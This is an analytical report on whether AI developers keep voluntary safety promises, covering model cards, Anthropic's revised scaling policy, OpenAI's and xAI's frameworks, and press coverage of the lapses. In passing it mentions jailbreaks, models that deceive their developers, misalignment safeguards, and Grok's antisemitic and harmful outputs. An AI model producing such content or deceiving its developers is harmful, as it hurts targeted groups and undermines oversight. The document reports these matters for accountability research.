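When OpenAI announced its revised framework, it promised to go on publishing its results "with each frontier model release", and named GPT-4o and Deep Research among the models for which it had already done so. But GPT-4o's card had come out nearly three months after the model, and Deep Research's had taken 23 days (22 by TIME's count). OpenAI apparently counted a late card as publication with the release. It has a better excuse for Deep Research, because only Pro subscribers could use it at first, and far fewer people used it without a card than used Google's "experimental" model.

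OpenAI's explanation for omitting the GPT-4.1 card, that it was "not a frontier model", fits the new framework, which the company published a day after the launch. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any update that proves unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments" and sets no deadline, so it could omit the card without breaking its own rules. Bogen objected to this kind of reasoning, telling Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful recent models.

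OpenAI also had a practical reason to change how it worked, since it was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and wanted automated tests that could keep up. The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews, and quoted OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, as saying that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Faster tests might justify more frequent releases, but they should also make it easier to publish the results on time.

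### Anthropic's changes in 2025

In March 2025 Anthropic removed the White House commitments from its website. This did not in itself cancel the commitments, but no official body monitored compliance, so a company's own website was one of the few places where the public could learn which promises it still recognised.

Anthropic has been more open about changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Its changelog, reproduced in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives reasons even for changes that weaken the policy. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic lengthened one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, because it no longer expected dangerous abilities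 to emerge in neat groups. Karnofsky's defence fits these changes well, because Anthropic had tried a rule, found a fault in it and explained the fault.

The next change is harder to assess because of its timing. The policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and it included a security standard against the theft of model weights. Anthropic narrowed that standard on 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not have to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The change extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

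Anthropic's reason was that insiders added little to the risk of a biological attack. It expected that risk to rise if many people could use an unprotected model, and it thought a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

Karnofsky's later account suggests a further reason. He recalled that staff disagreed about what the standard required, with some thinking that even technically skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. He considered that unrealistic in the time available. He did not say that this was why Anthropic changed the rule. But if the company could not have met the stricter reading before the launch, the changelog, which covers only risk, left out something readers would have wanted to know.

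### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of the policy, which went much further. Under earlier versions, if its models became too capable for its protections, the company would stop training or releasing them until the protections caught up. Anthropic now lists the protections it thinks the whole industry needs, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

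Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, meaning one that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. It also promises to delay if every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, has strong protections. Williams and Freund explain that this reverses the old arrangement, in which Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if rivals did not follow. It now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if rivals have strong protections or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

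Anthropic has replaced the promise to pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it does not treat as binding, and a Risk Report published every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks, and in them the company explains why it has decided to continue.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the company's reasons in an interview with TIME, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. He said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy contains the same argument, that if careful developers pause and others do not, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

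Karnofsky put more weight on faults in the old policy. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood that the policy would then require security against state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without a pause that might last years. Everyone knew that declaring that a model had reached a threshold could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models were not yet that capable, although he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements.

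Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alarm anyone. A company can spend a long time in what he calls a "grey zone", where it cannot prove that a model is either safe or dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought that a company that paused on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm.

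In his history of the policy, Karnofsky also says he believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on weapons topics far better than they would have without the RSP, because a public goal forced many departments to cooperate. He thinks the goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable and missing it would have been embarrassing, and he expects the Roadmap to work in the same way. But staff met that goal under a policy that threatened a pause, so their success does not show that embarrassment alone is enough.

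Risk assessments come under pressure because the company judges its own models and faces the consequences of an unfavourable result. Another possible remedy was for Anthropic to keep those consequences but have someone else judge the models. It has moved only a little in that direction. According to Williams and Freund, an outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only if a model is highly capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations exist to do more.

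### How people received version 3

The news spread beyond specialists, mostly in a simplified form. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, summarising TIME's article, described a promise never to train a system unless Anthropic could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The promise had never been that firm, because of the exception for rivals. Enterprise AI World's full headline linked the change to threats from the US Department of Defense, with which Anthropic was then in dispute. But Karnofsky had already been pushing for the revision for about a year.

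People who follow AI safety closely argued about what Anthropic had led them to believe. In the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the RSP as binding. They had told the critic to hold the company to it. The critic argued that if Anthropic meant the promise to depend on its competitors, it should have said so plainly. Another reader accepted that a living document would change, but had expected adjustments to the protections, not the removal of the pause. This reader said people had made career decisions based on the promise.

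Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental changes, as in other projects he had worked on. He also said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. When a reader quoted his earlier statement, in an essay, that companies would delay their models "if needed", he pointed to a later passage in the same essay that recommended an escape clause. His record on this is fairly consistent, but others also spoke for the policy. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

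To some observers, the revision only confirmed what they already thought. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as saying he would feel betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the policy. He asked people to remember that he had called it empty. One reader who wanted to give him credit asked where he had said so beforehand.

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, took a negative view of the change at first but came round to it. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. They thought the company could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and invoke the exception when the time came, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the last option, because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to understate how much risk its models added. They still worried that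 other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic was "grading its own homework".

This is a good argument for being honest about a promise the company no longer intends to keep, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic was free to drop the promise. Version 3 explains its changes, as the Seoul commitments require, and does so more fully than OpenAI's revision did. It is much harder to reconcile with paragraph IV, the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds, because Anthropic changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Karnofsky's test also doesn't cover the complaint of people who relied on the old policy, since a revision can break a promise even if it is good policy.

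Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* again within six weeks, with version 3.1 (2026) dated 2 April. Companies expect to keep revising their frameworks even where the law requires them to have one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and European law, says the company expects its approach to "continue to evolve".

Karnofsky does not claim that voluntary policies can keep the risks low. He expects that no leading company will slow down significantly because of such a policy, and he thinks regulators would be right to conclude that "we can't leave this up to the companies". A LessWrong reader wished Karnofsky had not left that sentence until two-thirds of the way through his post.

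## The sceptics' case: publicity cannot enforce a voluntary promise

Sceptics go further than Karnofsky and argue that publicity cannot make a company keep a voluntary promise. Some of the people who publicised broken promises hold this view. Joseph Miller, whose group organised the parliamentarians' letter to Google, told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working". The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that tracks AI companies' promises, gave a similar warning when it published its first grades. Its programme manager, Jimmy Pham, wanted governments and civil society to stop companies from "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" they did not keep.

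The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had already made this argument in 2024, when it discussed the Seoul commitments in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*. It considered safety frameworks useful as one of several layers of defence, but said companies could violate them "without serious repercussions". It thought campaigners should spend most of their political effort elsewhere.

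In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted more specifically that frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", a line that Model Republic, a newsletter from The Midas Project, later quoted. They argued that training a leading model costs so much that developers depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not tolerate a safety policy that reduces their returns. They also doubted that public pressure could outweigh this, citing Meta, which had no framework at the time and had apparently suffered no political or commercial harm as a result.

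One reader, who worked for an organisation that campaigns for stronger self-governance, thought the prediction much too strong. The reader argued that a company that drops a safety policy looks hypocritical to its staff, partners and regulators, and may face legal claims if it used the policy to attract customers or investors. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause supports the prediction, but not the word "easily", because the policy had lasted almost two and a half years and Anthropic had introduced its ASL-3 protections under it.

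### Why exposure might not work

One obstacle is that the breaches are technical. Before people can be angry about a late model card, someone has to explain what a model card is and why an "experimental" release counts as a release. Miranda Bogen's complaint that companies used technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing evaluations describes the same difficulty. Even reporters made mistakes about the promises. TIME dated the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, wrote that xAI released its draft framework at the Seoul summit, but it did so nine months later, at the time of the Paris summit. These are small errors, but if journalists covering the subject confuse the summits, few of their readers will be able to judge a company's denial.

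A company also decides for itself whether it has complied. Model Republic describes OpenAI's release in February 2026 of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but it had no robust test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the question before the release, so OpenAI's interpretation stood.

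Silence can also be an advantage, because a company that publishes little gives critics almost nothing to compare with its conduct. In July 2025 one close observer of the industry admitted to writing very little criticism of xAI and Meta, explaining that those companies did less on safety and so there was less to write about. If other critics work the same way, the more open companies will receive most of the bad publicity. They also lose ground if they delay a model to keep a promise and their rivals do not delay theirs.

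Finally, shame works best on a company with a good reputation. Supporters of the letter to Google gave this as a reason for choosing Google, since people already expected little of Meta and xAI. That may have been sensible for a campaign, but it implies that publicity is weakest against the companies with the worst records, so the sceptics' argument is easiest to test on those companies.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

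The Seoul commitments are a fairly clean test because sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the same date. The Midas Project graded them in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and announced the results on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise.

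Two of the six signatories that METR listed without a framework, 01.AI and MiniMax, had joined only days before the deadline. The other four were among the original sixteen: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. Of the remaining twelve, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That leaves ten of the sixteen with a framework for severe risks, if xAI's draft counts. The Midas Project found that only six had kept the whole promise, so it must have considered at least four of these frameworks incomplete.

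The Midas Project found that many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, addressed the risks that safety experts had warned about, such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. But it found the risk thresholds vague at every company. Some frameworks also contained broad exceptions. Meta promised certain protections against theft only as far as they were "commercially practicable", and Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Clauses like these let a company omit a protection because of its cost, or because competitors have not adopted it, and still claim to be following its framework.

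The sceptics were partly wrong about the deadline. Meta, which Hermle and Leicht had used as their example, published its first framework shortly before the date it had promised. A public commitment with a fixed date seems to have prompted action from a company they thought had no reason to act.

Publicity after the deadline achieved less. The twelve companies with a framework in December 2025 were the same twelve that METR had listed early that year. Ten months after The Midas Project published its grades, none of the missing companies had produced a framework. Some may have had other reasons; Inflection, for example, may no longer have considered itself a frontier developer. But none of the four original signatories appears to have been embarrassed enough to write a framework.

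### xAI and Grok 4

xAI met the deadline with an eight-page document, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025). It applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it covered neither the models that people were already using nor those the company was then building.

The draft also left out its most important numbers. xAI listed tests it might use to measure dangerous abilities, but gave the limit for each as "X%", with an example in brackets. The example for a test of practical virology was 15%. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on that test, and the best language model in January 2025 scored 35.4%. A 15% limit would have been strict, because xAI's safeguards would have had to keep its model's score well below what other models could already achieve. But xAI did not adopt that limit, and said it would choose the tests and set the limits for misuse in a later version.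 The draft said safeguards were adequate "only if" a model scored within the stated thresholds, but it did not state any. xAI also left open the option of releasing a model that failed a test if the expected benefits outweighed the risks.

xAI planned to publish an updated version within three months. The Midas Project noticed when that date, 10 May, passed without one, and Çelebi reported it four days later. In July, still without a finished framework, xAI released Grok 4, its most advanced model, and did not publish a system card.

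For *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) asked xAI whether a card for Grok 4 existed or would be published, and received no answer. xAI had not published safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either. Nolan contrasted this with Musk's warnings since 2014 that AI threatened humanity and his campaigning for stricter regulation.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and a break with the practices of other major developers. In Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but said they at least did "something, anything" to assess a model before release and record their findings. Marks works for a competitor and so had an interest in criticising the release, but the comments show that rivals were willing to speak out against a company that did even less than they did.

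Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied on X that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. He did not answer Marks's other questions about what xAI had tested, whether it had tested properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. An anonymous researcher on LessWrong who had tried the model thought it had no meaningful safety protections. xAI could have refuted this by publishing its own results.

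Hendrycks is also a director of the Center for AI Safety, whose newsletter had warned a year earlier that companies could break such promises without serious consequences. xAI's conduct fits that warning well, although it is not clear that leaving out the card broke a promise. xAI never signed the White House commitments, and the Seoul commitments set no date for publishing test results. xAI's draft only listed information the company "may publish", and it may not have covered Grok 4 at all if xAI was already developing the model in February. The missing framework made a less striking headline than the missing card, but it is the clearer failure.

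The company did respond to another kind of publicity that month. After an earlier version of Grok made antisemitic posts, xAI apologised, and when it found related problems in Grok 4, it changed the model's instructions and published the details. Anyone could see what was wrong with the posts, but a missing system card is harder to notice, and xAI apparently felt able to ignore questions about it. xAI published the finished version of its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) on 20 August. According to a hostile review, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company had never put the draft into practice.

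### Meta's Llama 4 card

Meta's conduct was less extreme, since it published a card for Llama 4 when it released the model in April 2025, but critics complained that the card was too short. Fortune (2025) mentioned it alongside Google's missing card and OpenAI's late one, in an article where experts warned that companies were backsliding on their promises.

A model card with little detail is hard to turn into a scandal. Meta had published its card on time, so critics were left to argue about how much detail was enough. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for five of the seven items that the White House commitments required in a public report, but none for reporting on societal risks or adversarial testing. These scores predate Llama 4, but they show that a company can cover most of the required topics and still omit some of the most important safety information.

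### What the scorecards show

Wang and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure compliance with a set of voluntary promises. They took each indicator word for word from the White House text. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreeing on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, which suggests that even people who study them closely cannot always tell whether a company has complied.

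The results support the sceptics' account of what motivates companies. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which helps them sell a product, and Wang and colleagues attribute this reporting to market forces. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations, and a voluntary promise had not persuaded the other eleven to do so.

Larger and better-known developers did better, as one would expect if reputation matters. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. But Wang and colleagues did not measure whether publicity caused the difference. Some members are among the world's richest companies and can more easily afford to write and publish such reports. All six also signed in July 2023, before nine of the other ten.

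The average of 53% is probably too high. Companies scored highest on the promise to mark AI-generated images and sound, at 92%, but many earned those points only because they made no image or sound models. The lowest average was for protecting model weights from theft. It is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results section, because Palantir, a data analysis company, received no points in one count and full marks in the other. The study also provides little evidence about lateness, because none of its indicators covers when a company published. OpenAI came first even though it had published its card for GPT-4o nearly three months after releasing the model. xAI was not included because it had never signed.

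The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) covers some of these gaps because its reviewers look beyond a single set of promises. It gave failing overall grades to two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. The institute warned that these grades partly reflect differences in culture and law. Companies score higher for governing themselves and sharing information, which Chinese companies do less, and China already regulates advanced AI. Zhipu's lack of a framework may therefore mean something different from the same lack in America or Britain, where governments relied on the promises instead of a law.

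The reviewers finished scoring in early July, before xAI released Grok 4, so the missing card did not count against xAI. In December, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that xAI, Meta and DeepSeek had received some of the worst grades in the next index. According to Axios, by July 2026 Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. Anthropic ranked first with only a C+. xAI showed little sign of being pressured by bad grades, and Meta's rise could have had other causes.

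### The case for keeping a record

People who compile trackers and grades can accept much of this. The creator of the Seoul tracker called its grades "one opinionated take" and asked readers not to take them too seriously. According to the creator, many people had counted on companies to compete for a reputation for safety, while another theory was that companies would try out practices that lawmakers could later adopt. The creator saw little urgency about competing for such a reputation and thought the frameworks differed mostly in how vague they were, but still hoped a report card would show outsiders that some frameworks deserved more trust than others.

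Such a record can be useful even if the company ignores it at the time. xAI's missed deadline became news because The Midas Project had kept track of it. Nolan used the Future of Life Institute's index to put Grok 4 in context within weeks of the scoring. In July 2026, companies' earlier promises to pause were still available, so the index's reviewers could accuse four of them of "moving the goalposts".

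Some evidence comes from an older industry. Since 2015 a group called Ranking Digital Rights has scored telecommunications and technology companies on how well they respect their users' rights. Kogen (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues, studied the group's 2018 index using internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the index strengthened campaigners' movements by giving them clear and newsworthy information. This supports the case for keeping records, but the finding is about campaigners, so sceptics could accept it and still doubt that the companies changed because of their scores.

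The Future of Life Institute gives one example of a company yielding to publicity. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the institute's index to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which governs how employees can raise concerns. It did so only after journalists revealed that the policy severely restricted criticism of the company. Exposure can therefore make a company disclose something it had kept private, at least when the company has a reputation to protect and the story is easy to understand. But OpenAI's exposure did not lead the other companies in the index to publish their own policies in full.

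## How widely were the episodes noticed?

Publicity can put pressure on a company only if people hear about its conduct, and news coverage of these episodes was narrow. Web searches found 14 articles from 2025 with original reporting, all from five outlets: TechCrunch, Fortune, Axios, TIME and the newsletter Transformer. They also found 17 rewrites, summaries and copies, many on small websites.

### Who reported what

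In the table, an article counts as original if its writer obtained new comments or was among the first to find the story in a company's own documents. The figures come from searches by company, document and headline. They are minimums, because such searches easily miss broadcasts, print stories and paywalled articles. The BBC, the Guardian, Reuters, the Financial Times and the Telegraph may have covered some of these episodes, and only a search of each archive could rule that out.

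| Episode | Who raised it | Original reporting | Rewrites, summaries and copies | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul deadline for safety frameworks | The Midas Project | None found | 2 | 19–20 February |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card, first missing and then thin | Transformer | Transformer, TechCrunch, Fortune | 4 | Late March to 18 April |
| OpenAI's revised framework | OpenAI, by announcing it | Axios, TechCrunch, Fortune | 3 | 15–18 April |
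| GPT-4.1 without a card | Apparently TechCrunch | TechCrunch | 1 | Mid-April |
| xAI's missed deadline for a finished framework | The Midas Project | TechCrunch | 3 | Mid-May |
| Grok 4 without a card | A software developer's blog | TechCrunch, Fortune | 2 | About a week from 10 July |
| Parliamentarians' letter to Google | PauseAI UK | TIME, Fortune | 2 | 29 August to 1 September |

TechCrunch published six of the 14 original articles and Fortune five. TIME and Axios write for general readers, but each published only one. No original report on any of the seven episodes was found from a daily newspaper, broadcaster or wire agency. The closest was the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (11 April 2025), in which testers worried that OpenAI was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. That story was about the time OpenAI spent on tests, which is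 easier to explain than a model card.

Most of the episodes were in the news for a week or less. The Gemini story lasted more than three weeks, mainly because Google kept giving reporters new developments to cover. They could report first that there was no model card, then that Google had promised one, and then that the card contained very little. Coverage then faded until campaigners revived the story in the summer.

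The Midas Project's grades for the Seoul signatories received less coverage. The group announced them through EIN Presswire (2025), a press release distribution service. A site called the Journal of Cyber Policy and a personal blog reproduced the text, but no article by a journalist turned up. Three months later, when the group pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline, TechCrunch covered it and other sites followed. Journalists may have found a broken promise by one company, especially one owned by Elon Musk, more newsworthy than grades for sixteen companies.

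Stories about safety documents did not necessarily get more coverage in 2026. Ground News, which groups articles on the same event, counted six articles under *OpenAI Just Changed Its Principles. Here's What's Changing*, about a new statement of principles that softened earlier safety commitments. It counted two under *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls*, about tighter security and a rethink of the Preparedness Framework. Both counts may be too low, because such services can split one story across several pages. When Axios reported in July 2026 that companies had weakened their pledges, its story again came from a watchdog, the Future of Life Institute.

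### A small circle of reporters and experts

Three reporters wrote all five of the Fortune articles. Beatrice Nolan wrote or co-wrote four, and Jeremy Kahn co-wrote three. Their expert sources also overlapped. Kevin Bankston criticised Google in both of the April articles on Gemini, and he was the only outside expert behind the second article's headline. In that article, Kahn and Nolan reported that the card was "meager" and "worrisome", and Nolan quoted both words again in August. Miranda Bogen, who criticised OpenAI's new framework in Fortune, works for the same advocacy group as Bankston. In TechCrunch's article on the thin Gemini card, the critics were Peter Wildeford and Thomas Woodside.

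Most of the outside criticism of Gemini's model card that April came from four people: Bankston, Wildeford, Woodside and Sandra Wachter. They were well qualified to comment, and a small group can still be right. But a reader who saw several articles on Gemini might have thought that many experts had examined the card separately and reached the same view.

Rewritten articles added to this impression. *Google's AI safety promises under scrutiny after Gemini report* (Bazmi, 2025) retold the TechCrunch article for a cryptocurrency news site, and Gülen retold it for Dataconomy, which also ran a Polish version. Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn* (2025) reported the criticism of Grok 4 to readers in India. These versions reached people who may never read TechCrunch, but they add no evidence about the companies.

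Gear Junction Tech's *Google's Latest AI Model Skips Key Safety Report* (2025) is a misleading copy of Fortune's first Gemini article. It lightly rewords the text and replaces Fortune's name with "Massima", so Google DeepMind's spokesperson appears to have given a statement to "Massima" on 2 April. Anyone counting headlines would wrongly conclude that a second newsroom had questioned Google.

The press and the campaigners also relied on each other. PauseAI cited Fortune's April article in the background document for the parliamentarians' letter, and based its accusation about paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments partly on Google's failure to tell reporters whether governments had tested the model. PauseAI UK then gave the letter to TIME, which asked Google again and got an answer. Fortune covered the letter the same day. Very few journalists were involved, but the campaigners would have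 had a weaker case in August if Nolan and Kahn had not asked their question in April.

The letter itself received less coverage than its 60 signatures might suggest. The searches found four items about it: one each in TIME and Fortune, a short summary from the regulatory news service MLex (*Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*, 2025), and a rewrite on an Indian telecoms site. None came from a British newspaper or broadcaster, although the signatories were British.

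### Errors that spread

Reporters got several basic facts wrong, and rewrites of their articles repeated the mistakes. TIME's and Fortune's articles on the letter both dated the Seoul summit to February 2024, although it took place in May. Nolan had given the correct month six weeks earlier in an article on Grok 4. The TIME and Fortune articles describe the summit in very similar words, so one may have copied the date from the other, or both may have taken it from the same source. TelecomLive's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety pledge in UK* repeated the wrong date and gave inconsistent numbers of lawmakers, with more than 60 in the headline and "over half a dozen" in the first sentence.

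TechCrunch made a different mistake about xAI. Its reporter Kyle Wiggers wrote that xAI had published its draft framework in February "at the AI Seoul Summit", in a passage preserved in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. The February 2025 summit was in Paris, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. Çelebi copied the error, as did TipRanks' *xAI Misses Deadline for AI Safety Framework Amidst Criticism*.

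Saying that xAI released its draft in Seoul was the more misleading of the two mistakes. xAI had made a promise in Seoul nine months earlier, and the draft only partly fulfilled it. A reader misled by the mistake would think the company had missed only a deadline it had set for itself.

Inconsistent names for the documents also made the coverage confusing. Gülen called Google's April model card a "technical report", and Bazmi called it a "technical paper". Google was then promising a separate technical report, which it published in June. A reader of either article could have concluded in April that the promised report was already out and nearly empty. Fortune put the first card's length at six pages, while TIME put it at eight.

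*OpenAI says it could ‘adjust’ AI model safeguards* (2025), an article reproduced by Youboox, overstated the clause about rivals in OpenAI's framework. It reported that if a rival released a threatening model, OpenAI "could do the same" once it had confirmed that the risks had changed. The clause allows OpenAI only to adjust its safeguards, and only under certain conditions. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* was more accurate, reporting that OpenAI might relax its rules but would do so cautiously.

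None of these errors undermines the main charge against any company, but a spokesperson can use them to dismiss an article. They also suggest that few of the people writing about the promises consulted the texts.

### Grok's antisemitic posts and the missing Grok 4 card

Two stories about xAI from July 2025 show how much more attention a visible failure can attract than a missing safety document. On 8 July, xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks on Musk's social network, X. The next day, the company released Grok 4 without a system card.

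The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI, lists 34 reports from 29 outlets on the posts in *Incident 1146*. The outlets include Reuters, the BBC, NPR, Al Jazeera, the New York Times, the Guardian, the Financial Times and PBS, which carried an Associated Press report. Late-night comedians joked about the posts, and the New York Times was still publishing opinion pieces on them the following week. None of the 34 headlines mentions a missing safety report.

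The searches found articles on the missing card in four outlets: TechCrunch, Fortune, Futurism and Storyboard18. This total is not strictly comparable with the database's total for the posts, because the database's editors were collecting articles about the posts and would have had little reason to add one about the card. Their list is also incomplete, as it omits Fortune, which described the posts in its article on the card. Still, nearly every type of news organisation covered the posts within days, while the four outlets that wrote about the card include no daily newspaper, broadcaster or wire agency.

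The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second database, which automatically gathers news about AI incidents. It is no better for comparing how widely the episodes were noticed. Its entry *Grok 4 AI Criticized for Biased and Harmful Outputs* (2025) lists three articles, all from outlets in the Balkans. One has a headline about public criticism of Musk's company, and the others are about a planned chatbot for children and Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's posts. A separate entry, *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025), covers offensive answers from earlier that month.

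Much of the difficulty is that both databases record harm. The OECD's monitor classed the criticism of Grok 4 as an incident because the chatbot had produced harmful messages, and treated the lack of transparency as making the harm worse. A company that fails to publish a test result has not visibly hurt anyone, so its failure may never enter such a database.

The posts may even have helped the story of the missing card spread. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), one of the first people to notice the omission, mentioned it on 10 July in a blog post about the instructions xAI had given Grok. In the Futurism article *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, Al-Sibai linked safety experts' alarm about the missing research to the chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler", and credited TechCrunch with finding the story. In May, too, Wiggers and Çelebi had reported xAI's missed deadline alongside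 the news that Grok would undress women in photographs. Reporters seem to have needed an example of bad behaviour to explain to readers why a document mattered.

American politicians also came to the subject through Grok's antisemitic posts. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), lawmakers gave xAI until 11 August to answer questions about the posts. They also asked which safety tests the company had completed before releasing updates to Grok, which is the kind of information a system card contains.

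Coverage in May 2025 followed the same pattern as in July. The AI Incident Database has 22 reports on an episode that month in which Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI's missed deadline, also in May, led to one original article and three rewrites.

### What the public knew

No published poll appears to have asked people whether they had heard of the missing Gemini card, OpenAI's revised framework or the Seoul commitments. Pollsters have often asked whether people trust AI companies and whether governments should require safety tests, but people can answer those questions without having noticed a particular breach. They may distrust the companies because of Grok's posts or because they fear for their jobs, or want compulsory tests without knowing that the companies had already promised to publish the results of voluntary ones.

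A useful poll would have to ask people what they had heard before it described the episode to them, and include an invented episode, because some respondents say they have heard of almost anything. Without such a poll, the only evidence is indirect. Hundreds of millions of people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free in the spring of 2025, while PauseAI expected a little over 100 people at its protest against the way Google had released it. Many more people may have known about the issue and not cared enough to protest, but the limited coverage makes it more likely that most had never heard of it.

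The parliamentarians' letter is also weak evidence of wider awareness, because PauseAI's volunteers had asked their MPs to sign it. The politicians who signed found the complaint persuasive once somebody had explained it, but they may not have read about it in the news.

Most of the people who noticed had a professional reason to, such as safety researchers and software developers. Willison mentioned the missing card while arguing that xAI would have to "do a lot better" if it wanted developers to build products on Grok. Some of the outlets in the table also have readers with money at stake. Fortune is a business magazine, MLex sells regulatory news to companies, and TipRanks, which repeated the story of xAI's missed deadline, is a site for investors. The general public may have missed these stories, but business customers and shareholders were more likely to see them.

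## Did customers or investors react?

Web searches found no business customer who said they had cancelled a contract or refused to buy a model because of a late, missing or weakened safety document, and no investor who gave that reason for selling shares or demanding a lower valuation. Some cases may exist, because many contracts are confidential and the searches did not cover shareholder resolutions or insurance policies. The closest thing to a customer complaint came from software developers such as Manton Reece and Simon Willison.

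If people reacted without giving their reasons, the effect might still appear in share prices, user numbers, revenue or valuations.

### Alphabet's share price

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has publicly traded shares, so a change in what investors think it is worth should show in the price. But most shares rise and fall with the market. Economists therefore look at the abnormal return, which is the part of a share's price change that movements of the whole market do not explain:

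abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

The prediction is usually based on how closely the share followed the market over the previous months. The table below uses a simpler prediction, that Alphabet's share price would move by the same percentage as the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

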